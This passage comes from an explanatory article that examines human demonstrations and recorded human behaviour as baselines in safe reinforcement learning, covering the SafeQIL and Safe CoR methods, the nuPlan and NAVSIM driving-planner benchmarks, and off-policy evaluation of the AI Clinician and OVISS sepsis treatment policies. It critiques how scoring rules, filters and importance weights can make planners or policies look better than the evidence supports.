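| CarPush2 | 0.14 / 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.45 |

Behavior cloning, which simply copies the demonstrations, stayed within the average limit in all four tasks that Papadopoulos and Vouros used when it was trained on safe data. They had only safe data but did not compare SafeQIL with behavior cloning. Behavior cloning might do badly with 40 recordings, since DSRL has about 2,500 per task in this simulator, but without that test it is unclear whether SafeQIL improves on copying the human.

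### Separate experts for reward and safety

A record with no violations shows one safe way to do the task but not how much reward extra risk would bring. Kwon and colleagues use two sets of demonstrations to cover both. A reward expert aims for the highest reward, and a safe expert puts the constraint first. Their method, Safe CoR (safe constraint reward), measures which expert the learner currently resembles more:

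$$\text{CoR}(s) = \frac{w(\Delta_R)}{w(\Delta_R) + w(\Delta_S)}, \qquad w(\Delta) = \left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{3}\right)^{-2}.$$

$\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_S$ are the root-mean-square distances from the current state to the reward expert's states and to the safe expert's states, respectively. If $\Delta_R = 1$ and $\Delta_S = 3$, the score is $0.5625/(0.5625 + 0.25) \approx 0.69$. A score above 0.5 means the learner is closer to the reward expert.

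Kwon and colleagues add this score to the reward with a weight of 0.1 and to the cost with a weight of 0.01. Acting like the reward expert therefore increases the reward but also uses up some of the cost budget.

The measure is crude because a root-mean-square distance to a set of states depends only on the average and spread of those states. If an expert drives in a circle, the state closest to the demonstrations by this measure is the center, where the expert never went.

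Adding Safe CoR to five existing algorithms in the PointGoal task improved both reward and cost for two of them. One of these, WCSAC, increased its reward from 12.74 to 14.95 and reduced its cost from 38.38 to 24.90, just under the limit of 25. Two others had lower costs but also lower rewards, and the fifth had a higher reward but also a higher cost.

In the MetaDrive experiments, both experts were programs, trained by the same algorithm under a loose cost limit and a strict one. A person could fill both roles by doing the task twice, once told to score as much as possible and once told to avoid every hazard. The difference between the two scores would also help show how much of the gap in Safety-Gymnasium between the human score of 11.39 and SAC's 27.47 came from caution and how much from the player's skill or the keyboard.

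## Recorded human driving as the correct answer: nuPlan and NAVSIM

Developers of self-driving cars often use many hours of recorded human trips on real roads to judge a planner, the program that decides where the car should go next. Unlike the MetaDrive drivers, who drove live, the people in these recordings can't react to anything a simulator changes. The scoring rules are also written in advance, whereas the highway studies tried to infer rules from recordings.

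### Distance from the human path

The simplest test treats the recorded path as the correct answer. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a large benchmark of recorded trips, includes a task in which the planner has to mimic the human driver. A common measure for such tasks is the average displacement error,

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert p_t - h_t \rVert,$$

where $p_t$ is the planned position at time $t$ and $h_t$ is the position the human's car reached at that time.

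Suppose a box lies in the middle of a wide lane and the human steers around it to the left. At four successive moments, the human's car is 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5 m left of the lane's center. A plan that mirrors this path, passing the box on the right at the same speed, is 1, 3, 3 and 1 m from the human's path, so its average error is 2 m. A plan that drives straight into the box stays closer to the human's path, so its average error is only 1 m, half that of the safe plan.

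Planners that ignore traffic can also score well on displacement error. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a later benchmark, cites a network that received only its own car's motion as input and still achieved state-of-the-art displacement errors on the nuScenes dataset, where about 75% of scenarios are simple straight driving. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, tested 83 planners and found almost no correlation between displacement error and how well the planners drove when they controlled a simulated car.

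### Log replay in nuPlan

nuPlan also has closed-loop tests, in which the planner controls the car for 15 seconds and the simulator scores the resulting drive. *CaRL* (2025), a paper on a reinforcement learning planner, describes the score as a weighted average of progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, on a scale from 0 to 100. Penalties multiply this average, and *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) notes that a collision with another vehicle usually reduces the whole scenario's score to zero.

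The human score comes from log replay, in which the simulator re-runs the recorded human trajectory and scores it by the same rules. In non-reactive tests, the other vehicles also repeat their recorded movements. In reactive tests, they are controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule that sets a car's speed based on the road ahead.

*PlanAgent* (2024) gives these scores for log replay and for PDM-Closed, a planner that follows hand-written rules, on two standard sets of scenarios:

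| Planner | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | Test14-hard, non-reactive | Test14-hard, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 94.03 | 75.86 | 85.96 | 68.80 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.51 | 91.79 | 65.07 | 75.18 |

The human trip ranks first in both non-reactive tests and second in both reactive ones, although the driving is the same in all four. *CaRL* reports a similar drop on Val14, from 93.5 in the non-reactive test to 80.3 in the reactive one. Its log replay uses a controller to steer the car along the recorded path, and a difference in replay method may explain why its reactive score is higher than *PlanAgent*'s.

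A hypothetical example shows why replaying a human's recorded drive loses points in the reactive test. A human waits at a light, 3 m behind another car. In the recording, the car ahead pulls away at 2 m/s², and the human follows one second later at the same rate. Five seconds after the start, the car ahead has moved 25 m and the human 16 m, so the gap is 12 m. In the reactive test, the simulated car ahead pulls away at only 1 m/s² and has moved 12.5 m after five seconds. The replayed human car still moves 16 m, so it hits the car ahead. A real driver would have braked. The low reactive score is therefore weak evidence of how well people drive, because the replayed car can't respond to the traffic around it.

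The non-reactive test has the opposite bias. The recorded traffic moved around the human driver, so it fits the human's trip perfectly but may hit a planner that drives more slowly. *NuPlan* cites earlier work in which such artificial collisions caused most of the failures in simulation.

Even in non-reactive traffic, recorded human driving loses about 6 points on Val14. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a later paper on nuPlan, says the metrics reward conservative driving, so planners that just avoid collisions and stay on the road may outscore planners that drive like people.

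### The PDM score in NAVSIM

NAVSIM uses scenes from nuPlan's recordings but tests planners that work from camera images and other sensor data. The planner sees the start of a scene and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A controller then steers a simulated car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The simulator calculates the Predictive Driver Model (PDM) score:

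$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

- **NC** (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- **DAC** (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- **EP** (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route as a share of what PDM-Closed achieves in the same scene, up to a maximum of 1.
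- **TTC** (time to collision) is 0 if the car would soon hit another vehicle by continuing at its current speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
- **C** (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within fixed limits.

A planner scores zero on any scene where it causes a collision with another road user, but its final score is an average over about 12,000 scenes, so more progress in other scenes can make up for the loss. If a planner would otherwise score 95, causing such a collision in 1% of scenes lowers its score by 0.95 points. It can recover those points by raising its average progress by about 2.3 percentage points. In terms of return and cost, the PDM score penalizes collisions within the return and sets no limit on how many a planner may cause.

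### Why the human scores 94.8

On navtest, NAVSIM's standard test set, the human scores 100% for collisions, road-keeping and time to collision, 99.9% for comfort and 87.5% for progress:

$$\frac{5 \times 0.875 + 5 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.999}{12} \approx 0.948.$$

Almost all of the shortfall comes from progress. The human covered less ground than PDM-Closed, which *NAVSIM* describes as an approximate safe upper bound. But PDM-Closed is not especially safe. *Driving on Registers* (2026) lists PDM-Closed's PDM score as 89.1 and its collision subscore as 94.6, so it causes collisions in at least 5% of scenes. A person who drives more slowly than PDM-Closed may be more careful. The progress ratio is also capped at 1, so the human gets no credit for going further than PDM-Closed in some scenes, and any scene with less progress pulls the average below 100.

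The human's three safety subscores of 100% follow from how the scenes were selected. NAVSIM's designers removed scenes that were too easy and scenes in which the human scored below 0.8, to ensure that every remaining scene had an acceptable solution and to exclude errors such as badly placed bounding boxes around other vehicles. Under the scoring formula, a human who hits something or leaves the road scores at most 0.5, and one who fails the time-to-collision test scores at most $7/12 \approx 0.58$, so all such scenes were removed.

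Before this filtering, the human averaged about 91 on the full dataset. Some of the lost points came from faulty labels and some may have come from poor driving, but the average doesn't separate the two.

The recorded driver also had the advantage of being able to react to whatever happened during the four seconds, while the planner had to choose its whole path at the start.

### The human filter in the extended score

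NAVSIM's second version keeps difficult scenes usable by waiving some penalties. Cao and colleagues add subscores for driving direction (DDC), traffic lights (TLC), lane keeping (LK) and two kinds of comfort (HC and EC). The extended score is

$$\text{EPDMS} = \prod_{m \in P} f_m \times \frac{5 f_{\text{TTC}} + 5 f_{\text{EP}} + 2 f_{\text{LK}} + 2 f_{\text{HC}} + 2 f_{\text{EC}}}{16}, \qquad P = \{\text{NC}, \text{DAC}, \text{DDC}, \text{TLC}\}.$$

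Each $f_m$ is the planner's subscore after the human filter, which *CLOVER* (2026) writes out as

$$f_m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the human's subscore } m \text{ is } 0,\\ \text{the planner's subscore } m & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a van blocks the lane. The human crosses into the opposite lane to pass it, which gives 0 for both driving direction and lane keeping. Three planners face the same scene. One waits behind the van and achieves 20% of the reference progress. Another passes the van and returns to its lane as the human did, with 90%. The last passes the van and then stays in the opposite lane, with 100%. If no traffic is coming and all the other subscores are 1, the results are:

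| Plan | Score without the filter | Score with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Waits behind the van | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Passes and returns | 0 | 0.97 |
| Passes and stays in the opposite lane | 0 | 1.00 |

Without the filter, the highest-scoring plan is to wait behind the van, which makes no sense if the van is parked for the afternoon. Adding the filter makes passing the van and returning to the lane score higher than waiting, but staying on the wrong side of the road then scores highest. The filter checks whether the human broke the rule, but not how badly or why the planner broke it.

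Cao and colleagues introduced the filter to handle situations like the parked van and errors in the labels. If the map omits a strip of real road, anyone who drives on that strip appears to have left the road. When the human driver breaks a rule, the rule or the map may be wrong, and looking for these violations is much faster than checking thousands of scenes by hand.

But people also break rules for no good reason, and the filter is most lenient where the human drove worst, which is strange for a safety test. If the recorded driver ran a red light, for example, every planner can run it without penalty in that scene.

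It also has an odd threshold. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *When the Score Becomes the Target* that the direction subscore falls to 0.5 when a car travels between 2 and 6 m against traffic within a second, and to 0 when it travels farther. By *CLOVER*'s formula, the planner is excused only when the human's subscore is 0, so it is excused if the human went 7 m the wrong way but not if the human went 4 m.

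A better filter would use a human violation only as a reason to inspect the scene. A reviewer could then correct the map, permit a brief lane crossing, or keep the penalty. Review would be slower, but few scenes would need it if people mostly follow the rules.

*WA-JEPA* (2026) notes that the extended test doesn't use the filter in its second stage. The scenes in that stage are artificially generated and begin near where the human's car was after four seconds. The final score is the product of the two stages' results.

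Scores from different versions of the software are also hard to compare. *DriveFuture* (2026) separately reports results from before and after a correction to the human filter. According to *WA-JEPA*, the corrected software recalculates the total after applying the filter. This may explain why *DriveSuprim* (2025) gives the human an extended score of 90.3, although the subscores it lists imply a total of at least 94. The older software may have waived penalties in the subscores but not in the total.

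### Two planners above the human score

In *DriveZero* (2026), a team at the car maker Xiaomi EV reports a planner that scores 95.3 on navtest, "surpassing the human driver (94.8)". The team first trained a teacher policy, DriveRL, by reinforcement learning. The teacher receives the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images, and it practices in simulated scenes that start from nuPlan recordings. Its reward at each step is

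$$r_t = h_t + (1 - d_t)\left(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\right).$$

Here $h_t$ is a penalty for a serious event, and $d_t$ is 1 if that event ends the drive and 0 otherwise. The teacher gets a bonus $g_t$ for reaching its goal. The six values $q_{t,k}$, between 0 and 1, measure safety, rule compliance, and comfort. Because they are multiplied, high values for five of them can't offset a very low value for the sixth.

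A second network, DriveZero, then learned to produce the teacher's paths from camera images. It proposes several paths and picks one using a component trained to predict PDM scores. Training uses no human paths as targets, but the recordings still supply the scenes and the teacher's goals.

In *TerraTransfer++*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) report 95.5 on the same test while relying less on human data. Their policy learned by self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive all the vehicles in a simulator. It covered over 2.4 billion simulated kilometers in 96 hours on 16 processors, starting from randomly generated traffic. A second policy learned to turn this behavior into eight-second plans, of which NAVSIM scores the first four seconds. For each training image, it generated 16 plans and kept the one that did best on collisions, time to collision and progress. The final camera-based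 planner learned to reproduce that plan.

Both methods show that a planner can score highly without copying human paths. But they select plans by criteria taken from the benchmark's score, so their scores partly measure how well they learned those criteria.

### What the extra points reward

The human driver already gets the maximum score for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. Better comfort could add less than 0.02 points, so a planner can beat the human's score of 94.8 only by making more progress.

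The formula also gives a minimum for how much more. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against reconstructing a PDM score from average subscores, because the penalties apply scene by scene. However, penalties can only lower a score, so the total and the time-to-collision subscore are enough to calculate the lowest possible progress:

| Driver | Time to collision | Progress | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
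| DrivoR | 96.9 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
| DriveZero | 97.3 | at least 91.2 (calculated) | 95.3 |
| TerraTransfer++ | 92.2 | at least 96.8 (calculated) | 95.5 |

TerraTransfer++ fails the time-to-collision test in about 8% of scenes, which Xiong and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. These failures lower its score by about 3.3 points, but its extra progress raises it by more. DrivoR, the planner from *Driving on Registers*, scores nearly the same as the human, though its collision subscore of 99.1 means it caused a collision in one of every 55 to 110 four-second scenes.

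The ranking depends on the weights. If time to collision had a weight of 7 instead of 5, the human would score 95.5 and TerraTransfer++ at most 95.1. A weight of 8 would put the human narrowly ahead of DriveZero too. *NAVSIM* reports that the top three entries in its 2024 competition stayed in the same order when all the subscores had equal weights, but the gaps between the human and the newest planners are much smaller. DriveZero leads the human by 0.5 points, while the scores from three training runs of an older planner, TransFuser, had a standard deviation of 0.56 points in *NAVSIM*.

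So the results don't show that these planners drive more safely than the human. They don't prove that the planners are more dangerous than people either, because the scenes were chosen in a way that guaranteed the human perfect safety subscores. A fair comparison would choose the scenes without looking at how the human did, correct the labels, and report collisions separately from progress.

DriveRL's results in nuPlan have a similar problem. *DriveZero* reports an average score of 93.01 across three sets of scenarios, each run with reactive and non-reactive traffic, or 93.57 when the policy compares several possible actions before choosing one. It also reports that DriveRL beats log replay in all six tests. In the three reactive tests, however, log replay can't brake in response to other vehicles. DriveRL also trained among vehicles that follow an approximation of IDM, the model that controls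 traffic in those tests. Its wins in the non-reactive tests are better evidence because that traffic favors the human.

Zhu and colleagues tested more directly whether higher scores mean better driving. The original PDM score gives driving direction no weight, so they built 42 pairs of plans that differed mainly in whether the car drove on the correct side. The wrong-way plans traveled an average of 8.80 m against traffic, yet the two groups' average scores differed by only 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

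They also compared planners before and after reinforcement learning. The smaller version of ReCogDrive, which trained on the PDM score as its reward, improved from 86.3 to 90.5 on navtest while its direction subscore fell from 98.0 to 96.7. But NoRD, which used the same kind of reward, improved on both.

Some gains from reinforcement learning disappeared without NAVSIM's controller, which smooths out abrupt movements before they are scored. In 288 difficult scenes where planners could update their plans every half second, reinforcement learning raised the Qwen-Drive planner's score from 69.7 to 83.4 with the controller. When the simulated car followed each plan exactly, reinforcement learning lowered the score from 78.7 to 39.8, and the number of scenes in which the car left the road rose from 26 to 111. The planner had improved only in combination with the controller, which may be acceptable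 because a real car also has one.

Zhu and colleagues did not test DriveZero or TerraTransfer++, both of which have also done well in HUGSIM, a simulator in which the planner repeatedly sees new images and updates its plan. TerraTransfer++ scored 0.548 there, while the best of three planners trained on human driving scored 0.266. Neither the DriveZero paper nor the TerraTransfer++ paper includes a human score in its main HUGSIM comparison. HUGSIM can still reward the wrong behavior. Xiong and colleagues found that in its hardest scenarios, a policy that accelerates straight ahead without reacting to anything scored 0.227, while their own planner scored 0.162 because it stopped to let oncoming cars pass.

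Zhu and colleagues' test of Plan-R1 in nuPlan most clearly separates safety from the total score. In non-reactive traffic, reinforcement learning raised Plan-R1's score from 85.5 to 88.9. The planner left the road less often, obeyed speed limits more and made more progress, but its peak jerk increased, and its at-fault collisions and time to collision showed no reliable change. Leaving the road less often is a safety improvement, but the 3.4-point rise is not evidence that the planner became less likely to hit another car.

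## Doctors' decisions as the baseline: sepsis treatment

Developers can test a new driving planner for collisions in a simulator. Researchers have no patient simulator they trust enough to test a treatment policy this way, and trying an unproven policy on real patients would be unethical. They have to evaluate the policy using records of patients whose treatment was chosen by doctors.

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, a treatment policy for sepsis that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020), they have traditionally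 given fluids first and added vasopressors if fluids weren't enough, but the right balance is still debated.

### States, doses and survival

Komorowski and colleagues trained the policy on records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other US hospitals. They used up to 72 hours of each record, divided into four-hour steps. Each step has 48 variables, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and doses. A clustering algorithm grouped steps with similar values into 750 states.

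At each step, the policy chooses one of 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The lowest level of each is no dose, and the other four are quartiles of the doses doctors gave. The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another, then calculated which action in each state gave the best chance of survival.

The reward comes at the end of the record. It is +100 if the patient survives for 90 days and −100 if not. (The test hospitals had no 90-day data, so there it depends on survival to discharge.) If a share $m$ of patients die, the average return, leaving out discounting, is

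$$100(1-m) - 100m = 100 - 200m.$$

This reward is the only measure of harm, with no separate cost function, so a treatment that leaves survivors with permanent kidney damage scores the same as one that leaves them healthy.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) objected in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the reward also ignores short-term goals such as adequate blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that treatments that improve such short-term measures have sometimes worsened survival. A CMDP could keep survival as the reward and count hours of very low blood pressure as a cost, but someone would have to choose the limit, and doctors disagree about which pressure is too low.

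### Estimating the value of an untried policy

The value of the doctors' policy is based on what happened to their patients. No patients were treated under the learned policy, so its value has to come from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a policy would perform using data from a different policy.

Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling. It gives each patient the kind of weight described earlier for testing a candidate policy on recorded episodes, with one factor for each step: the learned policy's probability of the recorded treatment divided by the doctors'. If patient $i$ has weight $w_i$ and return $R_i$, the estimated value in its simplest form is

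$$\hat{V} = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the estimate more stable but introduces some bias.

The AI Clinician recommends a single action in each state, so one disagreement with the doctors would reduce a patient's weight in the evaluation to zero. To avoid this, the researchers evaluated a softened version that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other actions the remaining 1%.

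Suppose 100 patients each receive two treatment decisions, with two options each time. The doctors choose the recommended option 10% of the time. A matching decision multiplies the weight by $0.99/0.10 = 9.9$, and a mismatch multiplies it by $0.01/0.90 \approx 0.011$. On average, the patients divide as follows:

| Matching decisions | Patients | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
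| Two | 1 | 98.01 | 98% |
| One | 18 | 0.11 | 2% |
| None | 81 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

Suppose 80 of the 100 patients survive, including the patient with two matches and 15 of the 18 with one match. The doctors' value is then 60, and the learned policy's estimated value is about 99. If the patient with two matches had died, the learned policy's estimate would be about −97.

### What a value of 84.5 implies

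In the test hospitals, the median estimate was 56.9 for the doctors (interquartile range 54.7 to 58.8) and 84.5 for the AI Clinician (84.3 to 87.7). These ranges cover the middle half of the results from 2,000 random resamplings of the patients, so they are narrower than 95% intervals.

Converting the values to death rates makes the claim easier to judge. The reward is discounted by 1% at each step, and the Boston records average 14.4 steps, so a survivor is worth about 87 points. If the test records are about as long, the doctors' value implies that 17% of patients die, close to the recorded hospital mortality of 16.4%. The AI Clinician's value implies that fewer than 2% die. It would be extraordinary if adjusting two treatments prevented nine out of ten deaths, and the estimate is much more likely to be wrong.

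The ranges also suggest that very few patients determined the result. A survivor with a full 72-hour record of 18 steps has a value of $100 \times 0.99^{17} \approx 84.3$, which is the lower end of the AI Clinician's range. In another test, the researchers delayed the slower laboratory results by four hours, because doctors wouldn't have had them immediately. The estimate was then 85.1, with a range of 85.1 to 86.0, which matches the values of survivors with 17 and 16 steps. This pattern would be expected if one survivor, or a few with equally long records, carried nearly all the weight in many resamplings, but confirming that would require the weights themselves.

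### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including three of the AI Clinician's designers, demonstrated this problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They trained a similar policy on Boston records and tested it on 3,855 patients. The effective sample size, which they define as the number of patients with a nonzero weight, averaged only 25. Those patients' records averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group, because a shorter record has fewer steps at which the policy and the doctors can differ. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched the doctors at every step for only 167 patients.

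Softening the policy, as Komorowski and colleagues did, gives every patient some weight but not much. If the 1% is spread evenly over the 24 other actions, the policy is about 2,400 times more likely to take the recommended action than any one of the others. Weights can become so extreme that *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020), which presents a successor called AI Clinician II, limits them to between $10^{-30}$ and $10^{10}$.

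As with the recorded drivers, researchers have to estimate the probability that the doctors would choose each action. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, found that the accuracy of off-policy evaluation depends strongly on how well calibrated these estimates are, and that neural networks can be badly calibrated on medical data. If the true probability of an action is 10% and the estimate is 5%, a step where the doctor's action matches that of the policy being evaluated counts twice as much as it should. Over 14 such steps, the weight is about 16,000 times too large.

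Komorowski and colleagues checked how much their result depended on the estimate of the doctors' behavior. They kept the learned policy fixed and estimated the doctors' policy in 500 ways. The learned policy's lower 95% bound was above the doctors' upper bound for only 66.4% of these estimates.

### Rare treatments

Gottesman and colleagues noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The algorithm has almost no data on leaving these patients untreated, so it may rate that option above aggressive treatment, which often has bad outcomes in the data.

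The AI Clinician has a safeguard against this. Komorowski and colleagues left out any transition that occurred fewer than five times, and they reported in their 2019 reply that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. This makes the policy less likely to recommend something that nobody tried, but a sequence of recommended actions can still be too rare to evaluate. Even if doctors chose the recommended action half the time at every step, only one patient in 16,384 would receive it at all of 14 steps.

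The reply also reports that a simulation with the AI Clinician's model of patients predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with an actual 22.5%. But the simulated patients received the doctors' treatments, so the agreement supports the model's predictions for those treatments, not for the AI Clinician's.

### Why no treatment scores well

A policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors should do badly in intensive care, but Jeter and colleagues pointed out that in the AI Clinician paper's own results, this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models the researchers built. Gottesman and colleagues found the same with one of their estimators. They explained that only untreated patients match a no-treatment policy, and those patients were healthier to begin with.

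Komorowski and colleagues give the same explanation in their reply, but deny that the problem affects the AI Clinician. They argue that if the estimate favored healthy, untreated patients, the policy would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors give them. This doesn't rule out the problem, because the algorithm learned the policy from its model of patients, and the researchers used importance sampling only afterwards, to choose among models and evaluate them. A policy that recommends plenty of drugs can still score highly if the few patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations were less ill than average. Publishing how ill the most heavily weighted patients were would help answer the question.

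Jeter and colleagues also claim that a policy can avoid having deaths counted against it by differing from the doctors in difficult cases. Komorowski and colleagues reply that when the policy and the doctors disagree, the data provide little evidence about which was right. That is true, but the estimate uses the results of patients for whom the two agreed in place of those cases, rather than treating them as unknown.

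### Lowest mortality where the doses matched

The 2018 paper also compares the AI Clinician with the doctors in a way that does not use importance sampling. Among the test patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses were close to the recommended ones, and it rose the further the doses were above or below them. Differences in how sick the patients were can produce this pattern even if following the policy does not save lives.

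In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 800 are mildly ill and 200 are severely ill. A vasopressor has no effect, so 5% of the mild patients and 50% of the severe ones die with or without it. Doctors give the drug to 10% of the mild patients and 80% of the severe ones. A useless policy recommends it to nobody.

| | Mild patients | Severe patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors matched the policy | 720 | 40 | 56 | 7% |
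| Doctors did not match it | 80 | 160 | 84 | 35% |

Patients whose treatment matched the policy appear five times safer because fewer of them were severely ill. Severity is a confounder, meaning it affects both the treatment and the outcome.

Gottesman and colleagues drew these curves for their learned policy, a random policy and a no-treatment policy. Mortality was lowest near a dose difference of zero for all three, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. Most dose levels are so small compared with the highest that recommending them looks almost the same on the graph as recommending nothing.

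The AI Clinician's curves have another weakness, which Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge in their reply. The curves average the difference between given and recommended doses over a patient's stay, so someone who received a liter more fluid than recommended and later a liter less counts as a perfect match. Despite these objections, *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) again reported the lowest mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendations.

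### Information that doctors had

Researchers can adjust for severity only if the data describe it well. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that an evaluation has to include whatever information the doctors used. If a doctor sees a patient turning gray and gives extra treatment, and the patient then dies, the treatment will seem to have caused the death unless something in the record reflects what the doctor saw.

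Grouping patients into states discards more information. Gottesman and colleagues (2018) sorted the same patients into 100 groups five times, from different random starting points. The policies from the later four runs agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

Four-hour steps can reverse the order of events. Jeter and colleagues give the example of a patient whose blood pressure collapses and who recovers after receiving a vasopressor, all within four hours. The average pressure for that step may look normal, so the policy could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is coarse and call it a compromise with the available data.

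Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the AI Clinician with one-hour steps. For one patient, it recommended no treatment through hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues object that this version used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They add that one patient proves little. They are right that this version doesn't test the AI Clinician itself, but it does show that a policy trained in a similar way can get a high estimated value and still make recommendations that alarm doctors.

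The choice of patients may also have biased the results toward vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose doctors had apparently given up on saving them, because the doctors' decisions no longer aimed at survival. They identified these patients partly by whether they died. A patient whose vasopressors were stopped at the end of the recorded period was excluded if they died within 24 hours, but not if they lived. This removed some deaths that followed vasopressor use from the data. In the test hospitals, the AI Clinician would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors.

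### Vasopressin timing in 14,453 patients

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower decision in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, published in the medical journal *JAMA*. The patients were already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor, and each hour the policy decides only whether to start a second one, vasopressin. Its reward combines hospital survival with blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, blood lactate and an organ failure score, so it includes the kind of short-term goals that Jeter and colleagues wanted.

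The study, known as OVISS, trained the policy on 3,608 patients in California and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of these 10,217 patients, compared with 31% for doctors. Weighted importance sampling put the policy's value 31 points above the doctors', with a 95% interval of 15 to 52. Among 628 patients from the California hospitals, the difference was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129, so those data don't show which was better.

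Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared patients whose treatment matched the policy with those whose didn't, but adjusted for recorded differences in severity at each hour. Matching was associated with 19% lower odds of dying in the hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). Three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate is above 4 mmol/L, were associated with higher odds of death. Starting it in every patient two hours after shock began had no clear association with death. These checks are useful because simple policies had scored suspiciously well in the earlier studies, though a rule of never starting vasopressin would have been more like those policies.

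The result is sensitive to modelling choices unrelated to the patients. The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant with two-hour time steps, or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11).

Unrecorded differences could also explain it. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that a hidden factor would have to raise both the chance of matching the policy and the risk of death by more than 45% to explain the whole association. A factor that raised one and lowered the other could have the same effect. The data didn't include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly have an effect that large.

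There is also little evidence about the patients whose treatment the policy would change most. Gottesman and colleagues' 2019 guidelines suggest that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice, and a policy that nearly triples the use of a drug departs far from that practice. *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's appraisal for clinicians, notes that earlier randomized trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in mortality. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care director, told CHEST Physician in *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

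### Tests in hospitals

OVISS used only past records, although *Transforming sepsis management*, a review article, calls it a "prospective validation study". Kalimouttou and colleagues, who ran OVISS, write that bedside use would first require randomized trials.

The AI Clinician has moved closer to use in hospitals. Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, a copy of a trial register entry, describes a test in two British hospital groups in "shadow mode", where the doctors on duty don't see the system's recommendations. Another copy, FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations*, gives an estimated enrollment of 15. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* describes a follow-up study that runs the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. No results from the bedside study seem to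 have been published.

Other researchers study how doctors respond to the advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports an experiment using the AI Clinician's dose suggestions for 24 patient scenarios. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines indirect effects. This work matters because doctors in a hospital would receive the advice and sometimes reject it, so their results could be better or worse than those of the policy alone. But a change in what doctors prescribe does not show that more patients survive.

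No published trial appears to have shown that patients live longer when either system guides their treatment. The 2018 trade-press article *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients* reported that the AI Clinician matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. Past records can't establish this, because nobody knows how each patient would have done on a different dose. Komorowski and colleagues were more cautious in their 2019 reply, calling the system "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

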